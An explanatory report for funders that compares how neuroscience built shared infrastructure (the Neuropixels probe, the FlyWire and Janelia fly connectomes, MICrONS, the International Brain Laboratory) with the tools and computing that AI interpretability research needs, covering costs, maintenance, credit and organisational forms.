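# What Large Team Projects in Neuroscience Can Teach Funders of Interpretability Infrastructure

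## What is being compared, and why might brain research have lessons for AI interpretability?

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. It depends on equipment that many groups share, such as software for looking inside a model, computers powerful enough to run one, and public collections of earlier findings. Neuroscience funders have about twenty years' experience of paying for shared equipment, and have tried several kinds of organisation to provide it. Funders of interpretability infrastructure now face a similar choice between a permanent institute, an open platform, a consortium of existing laboratories, a nonprofit start-up with a closing date, and a company that already builds AI models.

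In spring 2026 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, invited proposals for an interpretability pilot on detecting and correcting deceptive behaviour in AI models. Grants run from $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years, according to Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026). The call itself, *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*, raises the possibility of "a significantly larger investment" if the pilot goes well. A wider Schmidt Sciences call on trustworthy AI offered up to $5 million, also over one to three years. Grants like these can pay for new methods but are less suited to supporting a tool that has to keep working for ten years.

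### Recording neurons and mapping their connections

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. To record them, researchers push a thin probe lined with electrodes into the brain. Each electrode usually picks up voltage changes from several nearby neurons, so software has to sort the spikes by neuron. This produces a list of spike times for each neuron, which researchers line up with what the animal saw and did.

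*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings made on an unusual scale from mice doing a single task. Each mouse saw a pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a small wheel with its front paws to bring the pattern to the centre, earning water for a correct turn. Twelve laboratories recorded from 139 mice, using 699 insertions of Neuropixels, the field's standard probe. The sorting software produced 621,733 candidate units, of which 75,708 passed strict checks for being a single neuron. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain, while a narrower set of regions carried information about the pattern on the screen.

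A recording shows correlations, but not whether the animal needs a given region for the task. Meshulam and colleagues cite earlier studies in which experimenters silenced a region that had seemed responsible for the task, and the animal sometimes behaved much as before.

A connectome, by contrast, records which neurons connect to which. Researchers cut the tissue into very thin sections, photograph each one with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron from image to image. People then correct the software's mistakes by hand, which is called proofreading. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the whole brain of one female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. Using the map, a researcher can start at the light-sensitive cells of the ocelli,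 the small simple eyes on top of the fly's head, and follow the connections to the neurons that carry commands down to the body. That path suggests how light might steer the fly, but this remains a hypothesis because the map doesn't show the neurons' activity.

### Reading, changing and decomposing a model's computations

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the last. These intermediate numbers are the activations, and researchers can copy them out while the model runs. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* describes a simple case. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back in and extracted a characteristic pattern of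 activations for each emotion. Then they gave the model messages from a user who had taken some Tylenol, and changed only the dose. As the dose climbed towards dangerous levels, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker. (None of this tells anyone whether the model feels anything, as Anthropic notes.)

This is the counterpart of a neuron recording, and it has the same weakness. A researcher can often read out information that the network never uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about both brains and AI models. The usual remedy is to intervene by changing the activations during a run and checking whether the output changes too. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal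 that spins webs, and it answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the researchers found a pattern linked to that word partway through the layers. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6.

Finding such patterns is harder than these examples suggest, because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, therefore define a feature as a direction in the space of activations, which usually means a particular mixture of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for these directions. Roughly, it learns to rewrite an activation vector *x* as a sum:

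*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed direction from a large dictionary and represents one feature, and each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises the gap between the sum and *x*. It also penalises every *f* above zero, so only a few features stay active on any one input. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

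Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features. When the model was prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its output was "Austin", and features for Texas were active between the prompt and the output. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento".

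They also drew the influences between features as a graph, and compared this to drawing a wiring diagram of the brain. The graph is much less certain than a connectome, because it describes a simplified stand-in for the model and gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. There is also no single correct dictionary of features. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained sparse autoencoders can learn different individual features even when those features occupy the same broader space. Two teams tracing the same fly neuron, by contrast, ought to get the same result. Funders considering paying for a public catalogue of features should ask how long its entries will remain meaningful.

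So the two fields do similar things, and Hu and colleagues argue that they have also made similar mistakes, beginning with too much faith in single units that seemed to stand for one concept. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, written by neuroscientists, notes that the pieces of a language model and their interactions are "all visible". That is not true of a brain. But a comparison of how the two fields are organised can be useful even if the scientific analogy is fairly loose. It mainly requires that both fields depend on tools that no single group would build for itself.

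### The six parts of shared infrastructure

Ghosh (2025), in *An Intelligent Infrastructure as a Foundation for Modern Science*, treats persistence as the defining feature of infrastructure. A laboratory's own script counts only once it becomes a durable service that people elsewhere use. He sorts neuroscience infrastructure into repositories, computing, standards (with knowledge bases) and platforms. Comparing neuroscience with interpretability requires slightly different categories, which add the instruments that produce the data and the terms of access for outsiders.

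| Part | Neuroscience | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments | Neuropixels probes | Code libraries that read and change activations, such as NNsight and pyvene |
| Data | Brain-wide recordings; the fly connectome | Dictionaries of features, some of them open to browsing on the website Neuronpedia |
| Software | Kilosort, which assigns spikes to neurons | Code that traces how features influence one another |
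| Standards | Neurodata Without Borders, a common file format; a common atlas of the mouse brain | Common ways of writing an experiment so that it runs on more than one system |
| Computing | Central servers that store and process recordings | Clusters that keep large models loaded for many users |
| Access | Public downloads and data browsers | Open-weight models; for closed models, the developer's permission |

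Some of these pairs match better than others. A Neuropixels probe is a manufactured object. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which has 1,536 recording channels. Interpretability's instruments, by contrast, are software. Copying them costs nothing, so nearly all of the expense is in writing them and keeping them working as models change.

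The two fields have little in common on standards. Neuroscience has standard file formats and formal tools for checking that files follow them, though Ghosh reports that adoption stalls wherever nobody pays for curation and support. In interpretability, compatibility tends to come from many researchers using the same tool. *eDIF* (2025), a proposal for a European computing cluster, adopts NNsight so that its users can write experiments in the same way as users of the American National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs large open models for outside researchers. According to the proposal, Europe's existing supercomputers are unsuitable because they are set up for general scientific computing, whereas interpretability researchers need to work interactively with a model that is already loaded.

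The fields differ most in access. Anyone can download the fly connectome, but Anthropic ran the spider experiment internally on its own model. The company released code for the method and a Neuronpedia demonstration on open-weight models.

### Why too little of it gets built

Suppose a software package saves each of the thousand laboratories that use it one working week a year, or roughly twenty person-years annually in total. The laboratory that wrote the package gets only one of those weeks. If upkeep takes half of one engineer's time, that laboratory spends far more time on the package than it saves, even though the field as a whole benefits, so a self-interested laboratory will let the package decay. Economists call such packages public goods because one group's use leaves just as much for everybody else and it is hard to make users pay.

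Code and open data fit this description, but computing time does not, because when one person uses an hour on a busy machine, nobody else can use it. The main problem with computing time is its cost, and NDIF describes the resources for studying large models as "not practical at institutional scale".

Academic rewards make the problem worse. Universities promote people for papers, and a software package usually yields one paper, at its launch. Westner, McCloy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cycling on the Freeway* that people who join later get no credit when others cite that paper, so starting a rival package is better for a programmer's career than repairing an old one. They estimate that, for each of five widely used packages for analysing electrical and magnetic recordings of the brain, between one and three people know enough to maintain it. One of the five, Brainstorm, has more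 than 43,000 registered accounts. The estimate is rough because it rests on who wrote which files, though even twice as many people would be alarmingly few. Several members of the team also maintain these packages themselves and would like more money for the work.

Grants could fill the gap, but they mostly go to new work. Westner and colleagues report that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health score proposals to continue existing software on "Innovation", alongside proposals for new software. Upkeep naturally scores badly on that criterion. Developers of the Miniscope, a miniature microscope that records neural activity in freely moving animals, found a way around this. The device was developed at the University of California, Los Angeles, and about 1,000 laboratories use it. In *Designing an open-source microscope*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, one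 developer recounts how the team kept applying for grants to invent new Miniscope features and spent a small part of each on training materials for the existing device. He had time for this as a postdoctoral researcher partly because he did not then plan to stay in academia.

The software that runs open AI models has a similar gap. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) examines llama.cpp, a program that lets people run such models on their own computers, and argues that the policy debate has focused on the shortage of computing power and overlooked the shortage of money for maintenance.

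None of this settles how much money a funder should move from small laboratories to shared projects, and many neuroscientists would keep the share low. Michael Stryker, a physiologist who has worked closely with the Allen Institute almost since its founding, told The Transmitter that the institute's work would not have happened otherwise. He also said that big team science should take up no more than 10 percent of the overall effort.

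### Who could build it, and how to judge them

The Allen Institute is an example of a dedicated institute, a lasting organisation with its own budget and salaried scientists and engineers. An open platform offers a tool, dataset or service to outsiders without requiring them to join anything. One example is NDIF, which began with a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. In a consortium, independent groups stay at their own institutions and agree on a goal, methods and rules. The mouse recordings came from a consortium, the International Brain Laboratory. Its founders set out to standardise a single decision-making task across laboratories, according to *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience* (Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues, 2017).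 A focused research organisation is a nonprofit start-up with a fixed term and one thing to build. Companies build tools for their own models and may release some of these tools. They may also let outside researchers work on their premises with agreed access, which is known as embedded assessment. These forms overlap, since the International Brain Laboratory is a consortium that also runs an open data platform.

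Four questions apply to all of them. The simplest is whether the organisation delivered what it promised, at roughly the promised scale and close to the promised date.

The next question is whether outsiders use the result. Reuse for a purpose outside the original study is better evidence of this than a download count. For instance, *BrainWideBench* turns the International Brain Laboratory's mouse recordings into a test of whether AI models trained on some animals' neural activity also work on data from other animals.

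Shared infrastructure also needs someone to maintain it after the first grant ends. Long-term funding is possible, since *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) notes that the Open Science Grid, a consortium that pools computing across American institutions, has had federal money since 2004. Maintenance also depends on stable jobs for engineers. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience needs a career path for software engineers*, written by engineers from the International Brain Laboratory, recommends permanent posts in central teams like Princeton's, where an engineer's job outlasts any one project. The Sloan Foundation has drawn a related conclusion and directs its research-software grants mainly at institutions and incentives rather than individual software projects.

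The last question, whether the organisation can change course, matters more in interpretability than in most of neuroscience because the methods change so quickly. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Ten months later, Lindsey and colleagues were using a different kind of dictionary, and the spider experiment of July 2026 used yet another technique. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. But an institute that had hired fifty people in 2024 to catalogue one model's features would now face a difficult decision about whether to continue, and the permanent posts that help with maintenance would make that decision harder.

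## How did neuroscience get a standard recording probe?

Neuropixels, the probe that the International Brain Laboratory used for its mouse recordings, began in 2013 with a budget of $5.5 million. The money came from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI, an American science philanthropy), the Allen Institute, and two British foundations, Gatsby and Wellcome. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience needs to empower early-career researchers, not fund moon shots* is an essay against giant projects, but it makes an exception for Neuropixels and calls the money "incredibly well spent". However, the $5.5 million mostly paid for a design, and laboratories needed much more before they could use the probe.

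### Probes before Neuropixels

On a conventional probe, each electrode had its own wire to carry its signal out of the brain to an amplifier. Thick probes damage tissue when inserted, so makers kept probes narrow, typically under 50 micrometres, which limited the number of wires. When HHMI announced the project in 2013, most commercial probes had no more than 16 recording sites, and a typical recording system cost about $125,000. The best probes most laboratories could get had 64 sites.

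Specialists already had thin probes with up to 200 recording sites, but these needed so many cables that a mouse could not carry one as a permanent implant, according to *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes* (Steinmetz, Koch and colleagues, 2018). Putting the electronics on the probe itself would solve this problem, but it required a modern chip factory. *A New Era in Neural Recording* (Garcia, 2021) reports that universities had only older equipment and that large commercial factories had little interest in small orders from neuroscientists.

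### Five million dollars for one device

Tim Harris ran the applied physics group at Janelia, HHMI's research campus in Virginia. He asked semiconductor engineers whether they could build a probe with hundreds of sites, and they told him it was feasible, but paying for it was harder. "We needed 5 million dollars—to make one thing," he says in Janelia Research Campus' *New Silicon Probes Record Activity of Hundreds of Neurons Simultaneously* (2017), and he thought a government agency would probably find that too risky. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Looking Deep Into the Brain With New Technology Bankrolled by Foundations*, the project cost far more than most government grants would cover, but far less than the large facilities that attract capital funding.

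Harris therefore went to private funders. HHMI and the Allen Institute joined directly, while Gatsby and Wellcome paid through grants to University College London (UCL). The partners hired imec, a nonprofit research centre for nanoelectronics in Belgium, to design and make the probes. HHMI reported a budget of €4.2 million at the time, though the Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Neuropixels silicon probes* reports €5 million.

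The plan gave the group 38 months to develop and test the technology, choose a version that imec could manufacture, and have it on general sale by late 2016. Imec opened orders on 31 October 2018, about two years late and more than five years after the partners signed up. When HHMI announced the sale, it said that it, the Allen Institute and Wellcome had contributed "several million dollars more" for testing, refinement and specification.

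In November 2016, as the original 38 months ran out, Wellcome awarded a further £2,287,189 to a team led from UCL. The summary of the grant, *Transforming brain recordings with next-generation probes* (Wellcome Trust, 2016), describes the probes as proven but says that widespread use still required new recording equipment, new software, training and a community of users. If the funders had stopped on schedule, they would have had a successful prototype that few people could use.

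### How the probe works

The part of the probe that enters the brain, called the shank, is a sliver of silicon 10 millimetres long, 70 micrometres wide and 20 micrometres thick. It carries 960 recording sites in a dense checkerboard. The wiring and electronics provide only 384 recording channels, so the researcher chooses in software which sites to connect to them. The channels can cover about 3.8 millimetres of brain using every site, or about 7.7 millimetres in less detail using half the sites. The researcher can record from another depth by changing the selection, without moving the probe.

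The shank and its base are a single chip. The base stays outside the brain, and its circuits filter each signal, amplify it and convert it into numbers (imec, 2017). The channels then take turns on a shared line (multiplexing), so the data from all 384 channels leave the probe on one pair of wires. Converting the signals on the base also prevents cable movements from adding false signals.

More channels would not necessarily have made a better instrument. *Time Multiplexed Active Neural Probe with 1356 Parallel Recording Sites* describes a device from the same period that could record from all of its sites at once. Its shank had more than three times the cross-section of a Neuropixels shank. Steinmetz and colleagues, who helped develop Neuropixels and so were not neutral, call the device NeuroSeeker. They list its electrical noise as 31 microvolts, against 5.5 for Neuropixels, and report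 that even ordinary room light could create false signals. NeuroSeeker's noise fell to 12.4 microvolts when researchers recorded from only half its sites.

### The software problem

Each channel takes 30,000 samples a second, and a computer normally stores each sample in two bytes. One probe therefore produces

384 × 30,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 23 megabytes per second,

or about 83 gigabytes an hour. Steinmetz and colleagues mention experiments with eight probes in one mouse, which at this rate would fill about 660 gigabytes an hour. Disks can cope with that. The harder task is sorting the spikes by neuron, which nobody can do by hand when there are hundreds of neurons.

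Spikes from a neuron close to the shank often register on more than a dozen sites at once, strongly on some and weakly on others, which gives them a recognisable pattern. A sorting program finds the spikes, groups those with similar patterns, and treats each group as one neuron. It can mistakenly merge two neurons with similar patterns or miss some of a neuron's spikes. The brain also moves slightly against the probe, so a neuron's pattern drifts up or down the shank during the recording, and the program may count it as a new neuron. Dense sites help because they let software detect the drift and shift the data to correct for it.

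In 2018 every sorting program still needed a person to check its results. Steinmetz and colleagues thought the main obstacle to full automation was the lack of ground truth, meaning recordings in which researchers already know which neuron fired and when. Researchers can simulate such recordings, but only as realistically as they understand the brain. They can copy real spikes from one part of a recording and insert them elsewhere at known times, but this relies on having sorted those spikes correctly. They can also hold a second electrode against a single neuron while the probe records, which is the most convincing test but so difficult that it yields very little data. Wellcome's 2016 grant set aside part of its work for collecting ground truth.

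Laboratories also need an acquisition program, which controls the probe and saves the data as they arrive. The Allen Institute adapted an open-source program, Open Ephys, for its own experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then gave the institute a separate grant to support other users of the program. According to NIH's *Expanding access to open-source data acquisition software for next-generation silicon probes*, the money was for staff to answer users' requests, maintain the code, improve the documentation and make installation simpler. The staff would also collect plug-ins that users had written and make them more reliable.

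The grant ran from April 2019 to March 2024 and paid $473,610 in the 2020 financial year. If the other years were similar, the total was about $2.4 million, or more than 40 percent of the original budget for the probe. With this grant, NIH paid for the kind of upkeep that Westner and colleagues complain its reviewers tend to mark down.

The software still needs updating because the hardware keeps changing. SpikeGLX, another acquisition program, lists separate releases for successive phases of the probe's development on its *History / Older versions* page, and each laboratory has to use the release that matches its equipment. In 2025 imec released a new programming interface for three families of probe, and the main version of SpikeGLX switched to it.

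### Getting probes into laboratories

imec was the only seller, and it charged €1,200 a probe. It had 600 ready in October 2018 and planned at least 2,400 more for 2019. Expecting a rush, the partners held a lottery for early delivery among laboratories that ordered 20 or more.

That price left out the cost of development. Recovering $5.5 million from the first 3,000 probes would have added about $1,800 to each, more than doubling what laboratories paid. The funders absorbed this cost so that more groups could afford the probes. (A laboratory also needs other equipment to receive the data, so €1,200 is not directly comparable with the $125,000 for a whole recording system in 2013.)

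Harris and his partners also decided against licensing the probe to a commercial vendor. This kept the price down, but buyers got none of the support a vendor normally provides. Laboratories that had tested prototypes took on the training instead. There were many of these laboratories, as more than 400 prototypes were in use by November 2017 at the Allen Institute, eight HHMI laboratories, 20 laboratories connected with Gatsby and Wellcome, and elsewhere. Later users helped each other in an online chat group, which had about 750 members by 2021. "I was afraid it might collapse, but we're doing fine," Harris told Garcia. UCL was still teaching a Neuropixels course in October 2025, according to *awesome neuropixels*, a community list kept by Fabre.

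The number of users grew quickly. In April 2021, flanders.bio (2021) reported that more than 400 laboratories were using the original probe. By July, Garcia reported that more than 450 were using it and that thousands of probes had been shipped.

### Later versions

| Version | What changed | Main funders | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | About a third of the size, with four shanks | HHMI; Wellcome, through UCL; institutes in Belgium, Norway and Portugal | First batch in 2019; results published in 2021; sales expected in 2022 |
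| NHP | A 45-millimetre shank with 4,416 sites, for monkeys | HHMI | Prototypes in a few laboratories by 2021 |
| Ultra | Much denser sites | Allen Institute, HHMI, UCL | Intended as a research tool, not a product |
| NXT | Smaller electronics and more simultaneous channels | NIH, about $13.5 million | Began in 2020; sales expected in 2025 |
| Opto | Light sources on the probe, for controlling neurons | Wellcome, NIH | Results published in June 2026 |

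Version 2.0 was designed partly to deal with drift. Its designers put the sites in straight columns, closer together, so that a neuron slipping away from one site would move towards another. Garcia reports that the developers could follow 90 percent of neurons for two weeks and 80 percent for two months. This is useful for studying learning, because researchers want to compare the same neuron before and after. Loren Frank, who was developing a rival type of electrode, doubted that the software could keep track of a neuron that fell silent for a while.

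Other versions of the probe met needs that the original did not. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* describes the NHP probe, which can reach deep into a macaque's brain but still records from 384 sites at a time. Ultra's closely packed sites make it easier to tell types of neuron apart, according to the University of Washington's *Probe powerfully records neural circuits during behavior*.

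NXT, the "third iteration" in The Transmitter's essay, had a budget almost two and a half times the original $5.5 million. Version 2.0 has about 5,000 sites but can use only 384 at once, because the electronics for more would be too bulky for a mouse's head. NIH's *Neuropixels NXT* describes a plan to shrink the base to an eighteenth of its original area per channel, with a projected 9,600 simultaneous channels in a mouse. The source of funding also changed. Harris had thought the first probe too risky for a government agency to fund, but after it worked, one paid for the more ambitious NXT.

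Harris expected NXT prototypes in 2024 and commercial probes in 2025. imec's 2025 programming interface supports NXT, but this does not prove that laboratories can buy NXT probes, because SpikeGLX covers prototypes as well as products.

By the time Neuropixels Opto was developed, funders were paying for distribution and support from the start. The Transmitter's *‘Perturb and record’ optogenetics probe aims precision spotlight at brain structures* describes how the probe shines light on neurons genetically modified to respond to it and records the effect at up to 960 sites. Wellcome's *Photonic Neuropixels probes for brain reading and writing* (2022) includes production at scale, sale at cost price, software and training. NIH's *Neuropixels Opto* (2024), a grant to the Allen Institute, covers modules for existing data-acquisition programs and trials at three outside sites.

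### Did a few million dollars change the field?

The full cost of the first version is hard to establish because the accounts may overlap. For example, Wellcome's 2016 grant could be part of the "several million dollars more". Some of that grant also went towards later designs. With the software grant included, a little over $10 million seems a reasonable guess, or about twice the usual figure. This doesn't include the time researchers spent teaching one another.

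The money was still well spent. For example, Edvard Moser's laboratory in Norway used Neuropixels to test a long-standing theory about grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. The theory predicted that the combined activity of a group of these cells, plotted in many dimensions, would form a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. Testing this required recordings from many cells in the same group. The laboratory recorded 149 of them and found the torus, which persisted even while the animals slept.

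Without Neuropixels, such results would probably still have come, but later. The number of recording sites on a probe had been rising for fifty years, and NeuroSeeker shows that other engineers were already putting more than a thousand on one shank. The consortium's more distinctive achievement was to get a reliable probe to hundreds of laboratories at a price they could afford.

Existing demand helped the probe become standard. Laboratories were recording with 16-site probes and knew what they would do with more sites. Matt Jones's group at the University of Bristol, one of the testers, went from recording a few dozen neurons at a time to more than 600. Primate researchers asked for their own version as soon as they heard about the first.

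The partners had also agreed to build one device, but they left its final specification open until scientists had tried the prototypes. This probably contributed to the delay, but it let working neuroscientists influence the design before imec began making thousands of copies.

The manufacturer, imec, may have been the hardest part to replace. It had equipment no university could match and, unlike most chip makers, would accept a small order. Interpretability funders don't need a factory, so most of the original $5.5 million has no close equivalent in their field. The NIH software grant is a much better guide to their costs, since it paid people to answer questions and keep code working for five years after the instrument was finished.

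## How did mapping the wiring of the brain become a shared pipeline?

A laboratory that bought a Neuropixels probe could start recording on its own, but mapping a brain's wiring takes more steps. The fruit fly map that Dorkenwald and colleagues published in 2024 needed more skills than any one laboratory had. Janelia, HHMI's research campus, supplied the photographs. Software at Princeton University traced the neurons, and paid teams in several countries corrected the traces. Fly specialists from more than 50 laboratories helped with the corrections and identified many of the cells. They worked together through FlyWire, an online platform that two Princeton laboratories created.

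E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit developing a rival method, considers proofreading the main cost of mapping a whole brain. The organisations behind the maps have therefore had to work out who should do the proofreading and what to offer them in return.

### From tissue to a wiring diagram

The finest branches of a neuron are too thin for an ordinary light microscope, so most teams use electron microscopes. At Janelia, Davi Bock's laboratory cut one fly brain into sections about 40 nanometres thick and photographed them all. This took 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Other Janelia teams use an ion beam to shave down a block of tissue and photograph each newly exposed surface. Their images are equally sharp in all three dimensions, but the method is slower and costs more. Berg, Beckett and colleagues report in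 *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025) that they ran seven of these microscopes for 13 months to image the brain and nerve cord of a male fly.

Software then has to align the images. The Princeton team trained a neural network to predict how far each part of one image must move to match the next. Janelia had earlier chosen ion beams partly because thin sections were hard to align, but better alignment software let FlyWire use the cheaper thin-section images.

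In the next step, segmentation, software assigns every point in the images to a cell. FlyWire's network detected the boundaries between cells, and a second program joined neighbouring pieces that seemed to belong to the same cell. Janelia and Google used a network that starts inside one cell and works outwards until it reaches the edge, a method that takes more computing.

Another program finds the synapses. The one FlyWire used estimates whether each point lies on the receiving side of a synapse, and if so, where the sending side is. It was trained on three tiny cubes of tissue containing 1,965 known synapses. Across the whole brain it found about 244 million candidate synapses, which Dorkenwald and colleagues cut to about 130 million by removing duplicates and doubtful cases.

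Many errors remain. In the male fly, about 18 percent of the software's detections were false, and it missed about 19 percent of the real synapses. To limit the effect of false detections, FlyWire's main analyses count two neurons as connected only if the software finds at least five synapses between them. If false detections occurred independently at the male fly's rate, five detections would all be false about once in 5,000 times (0.18⁵ ≈ 0.0002). The true risk is probably higher, because the software does worse on some types of neuron than on others.

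Proofreaders mostly correct segmentation errors, where the software has merged two neurons into one or cut off a branch. A few such errors can make a neuron useless for analysis, Sven Dorkenwald told The Brown Daily Herald (*complete map of fly brain provides a fruitful resource for neuroscientists*, 2024), but "just a few corrections make it usable." FlyWire's proofreaders concentrated on the main branches and left many fine twigs unattached, so the finished neurons include about 94 percent of the sending sides of synapses but only 45 percent of the receiving sides. Large connections still show up because they consist of many synapses.

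Specialists then sort the neurons into types by shape and connections, so researchers can find the same kind of cell in another fly. FlyWire began with the types from an earlier Janelia map, and its annotators revised more than 44 percent of them. When Berg and colleagues matched the male fly to FlyWire, they revised only about 4 percent of FlyWire's neurons. The first figure is a share of types and the second a share of neurons, so they aren't directly comparable, but the catalogue seems to be becoming more stable.

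Finally, engineers publish the map as a numbered version. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* analysed version 630, which had 127,978 neurons, while version 783 has 139,255. Both remain online, so anyone can repeat an old analysis on the data it used. Version 783 includes corrections up to 30 September 2023, according to *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system*, and proofreading has continued since.

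The table shows who did each job, mostly according to FlyWire.

| Step | Main skills | Who supplied it for FlyWire |
|---|---|---|
| Slicing and imaging | Tissue preparation, microscope engineering | Janelia, a dedicated institute |
| Alignment | Image processing | Janelia, then Princeton |
| Segmentation | Machine learning, large-scale computing | Princeton, with computing support from Amazon and Google |
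| Synapse detection | Machine learning | Janelia |
| Proofreading | Recognising neurons and software errors | Staff at Princeton and Cambridge, two contractors, fly laboratories, volunteers |
| Cell types | Fly anatomy | Laboratories in Cambridge, Vermont and Princeton, with help from other members |
| Versioned release | Database and web engineering | Princeton and the Allen Institute, with a 3D viewer from Google |

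### An institute, a platform and a government contract

Before 2020, most groups traced only the neurons they needed for their own questions. Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, point out that this left some regions well covered and others missing entirely. Janelia instead traced everything in about half of the central brain to produce a map known as the hemibrain. Proofreading it took more than 50 person-years of work over about two years. A dedicated institute could assign salaried staff to regions that no particular scientist had asked for.

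Janelia and its partners have since become about seven times more efficient at proofreading the same amount of tissue. The images of the male fly contain about six times as much data as the hemibrain's, yet proofreading them took 44 person-years. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the formal publication of the male fly map in September 2026 and described it as the largest brain map to date.

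FlyWire had no comparable central staff when it opened in 2019. It invited fly laboratories to correct the neurons they cared about, which produced useful results early but risked another patchwork. Professional teams at Princeton and Cambridge later worked through the remaining neurons and did most of the proofreading overall, so FlyWire was less of a volunteer project than its reputation might suggest. Still, more than 200 people made over 100 edits each, and the member groups include a high school in Taiwan.

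MICrONS mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex under a contract programme from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) published the main results in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. Researchers first recorded more than 70,000 neurons while the mouse watched natural videos, then imaged the same tissue with electron microscopes. The combined data show both how neurons connect and what they respond to, which the fly maps cannot show. Collecting both kinds of data from the same tissue also required the recording and mapping teams to plan around a single animal.

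| Map | Form of organisation | Size | People and time | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain | Dedicated institute | About 25,000 neurons | Over 50 person-years of proofreading in about two years | HHMI |
| Male fly | Dedicated institute with partners | 166,691 neurons | 13 months of imaging, 44 person-years of proofreading | HHMI, with Google as a partner |
| FlyWire | Open platform | 139,255 neurons | Opened in 2019, published in 2024; about 33 person-years of proofreading | NIH, Wellcome, the US National Science Foundation and others |
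| MICrONS | Government contract programme | About 60,000 excitatory neurons reconstructed, 500 million synapses | 14 recording sessions in one mouse, then imaging; published in 2025 | IARPA |

Labour is easier to compare than money, because each project drew on equipment and software that other budgets had already paid for. The MICrONS contract, for example, supported both the Princeton laboratory and the Allen Institute, which together developed the editing system behind FlyWire. If we assume that a proofreader costs $60,000 a year, though wages differ widely between countries, proofreading cost about $2 million for FlyWire, $2.6 million for the male fly and $3 million for the hemibrain. These figures exclude microscopes, computing and engineers' salaries.

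### Edit rights, credit and quality

Janelia paid its proofreaders, so it could release the hemibrain to everyone and ask only for a citation. FlyWire relied partly on scientists who were correcting neurons for their own research. These scientists needed some assurance that a rival would not use their corrections to publish first, but the project needed to share unfinished neurons as early as possible.

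According to FlyWire, "anyone is permitted to edit anything," though newcomers first had to join, complete the training and pass a check. Beginners practised on a full copy of the data, where mistakes did no harm. Members could see every correction immediately but could not share unpublished information with outsiders.

Before publishing an unreleased neuron, a member needed agreement from every laboratory that had identified it, made more than 10 percent of its edits, or judged it complete. A laboratory that failed to answer within a month counted as agreeing. Contributors could ask for co-authorship, and were likely to get it for many days or months of work but probably not for a few hours. A laboratory could appeal to an advisory board if another tried to block its paper. Once a neuron had appeared in a paper, anyone could use the published version with a citation.

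These rules depended on a reliable record of who had done what. *CAVE* (Dorkenwald, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that stores successive versions of a map and its annotations. On its *Consortium* page, FlyWire thanks everyone who made at least one edit or labelled at least one neuron. *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* goes further by naming the people who made more than 1,000 edits to the neurons it used. This is more credit than software maintainers usually get, but an acknowledgement still counts for less than authorship in an academic career.

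To measure quality, expert proofreaders rechecked 826 randomly chosen neurons without knowing which ones were part of the test. The original versions scored 99.2 percent by volume on a measure that penalises both missing and wrongly attached pieces. This score is compatible with the low share of receiving synapses because thin twigs take up little volume.

A test like this would not catch every kind of error. Three consortium members noticed that the neurons around one lopsided structure in the fly's brain seemed to be on the wrong side. The original images were mirror images of the real brain. The team corrected the labels, but for technical reasons the images remain reversed. Proofreaders could have traced every neuron perfectly without noticing the reversal, which is a good argument for opening a map to specialists before it is finished.

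By then the software's draft already covered the whole brain. The scarce resource was the time of people who could recognise a mistake, and FlyWire's main organisational achievement was persuading enough of them to work on the same draft. (Automated labels for features in AI models will need similar checking.)

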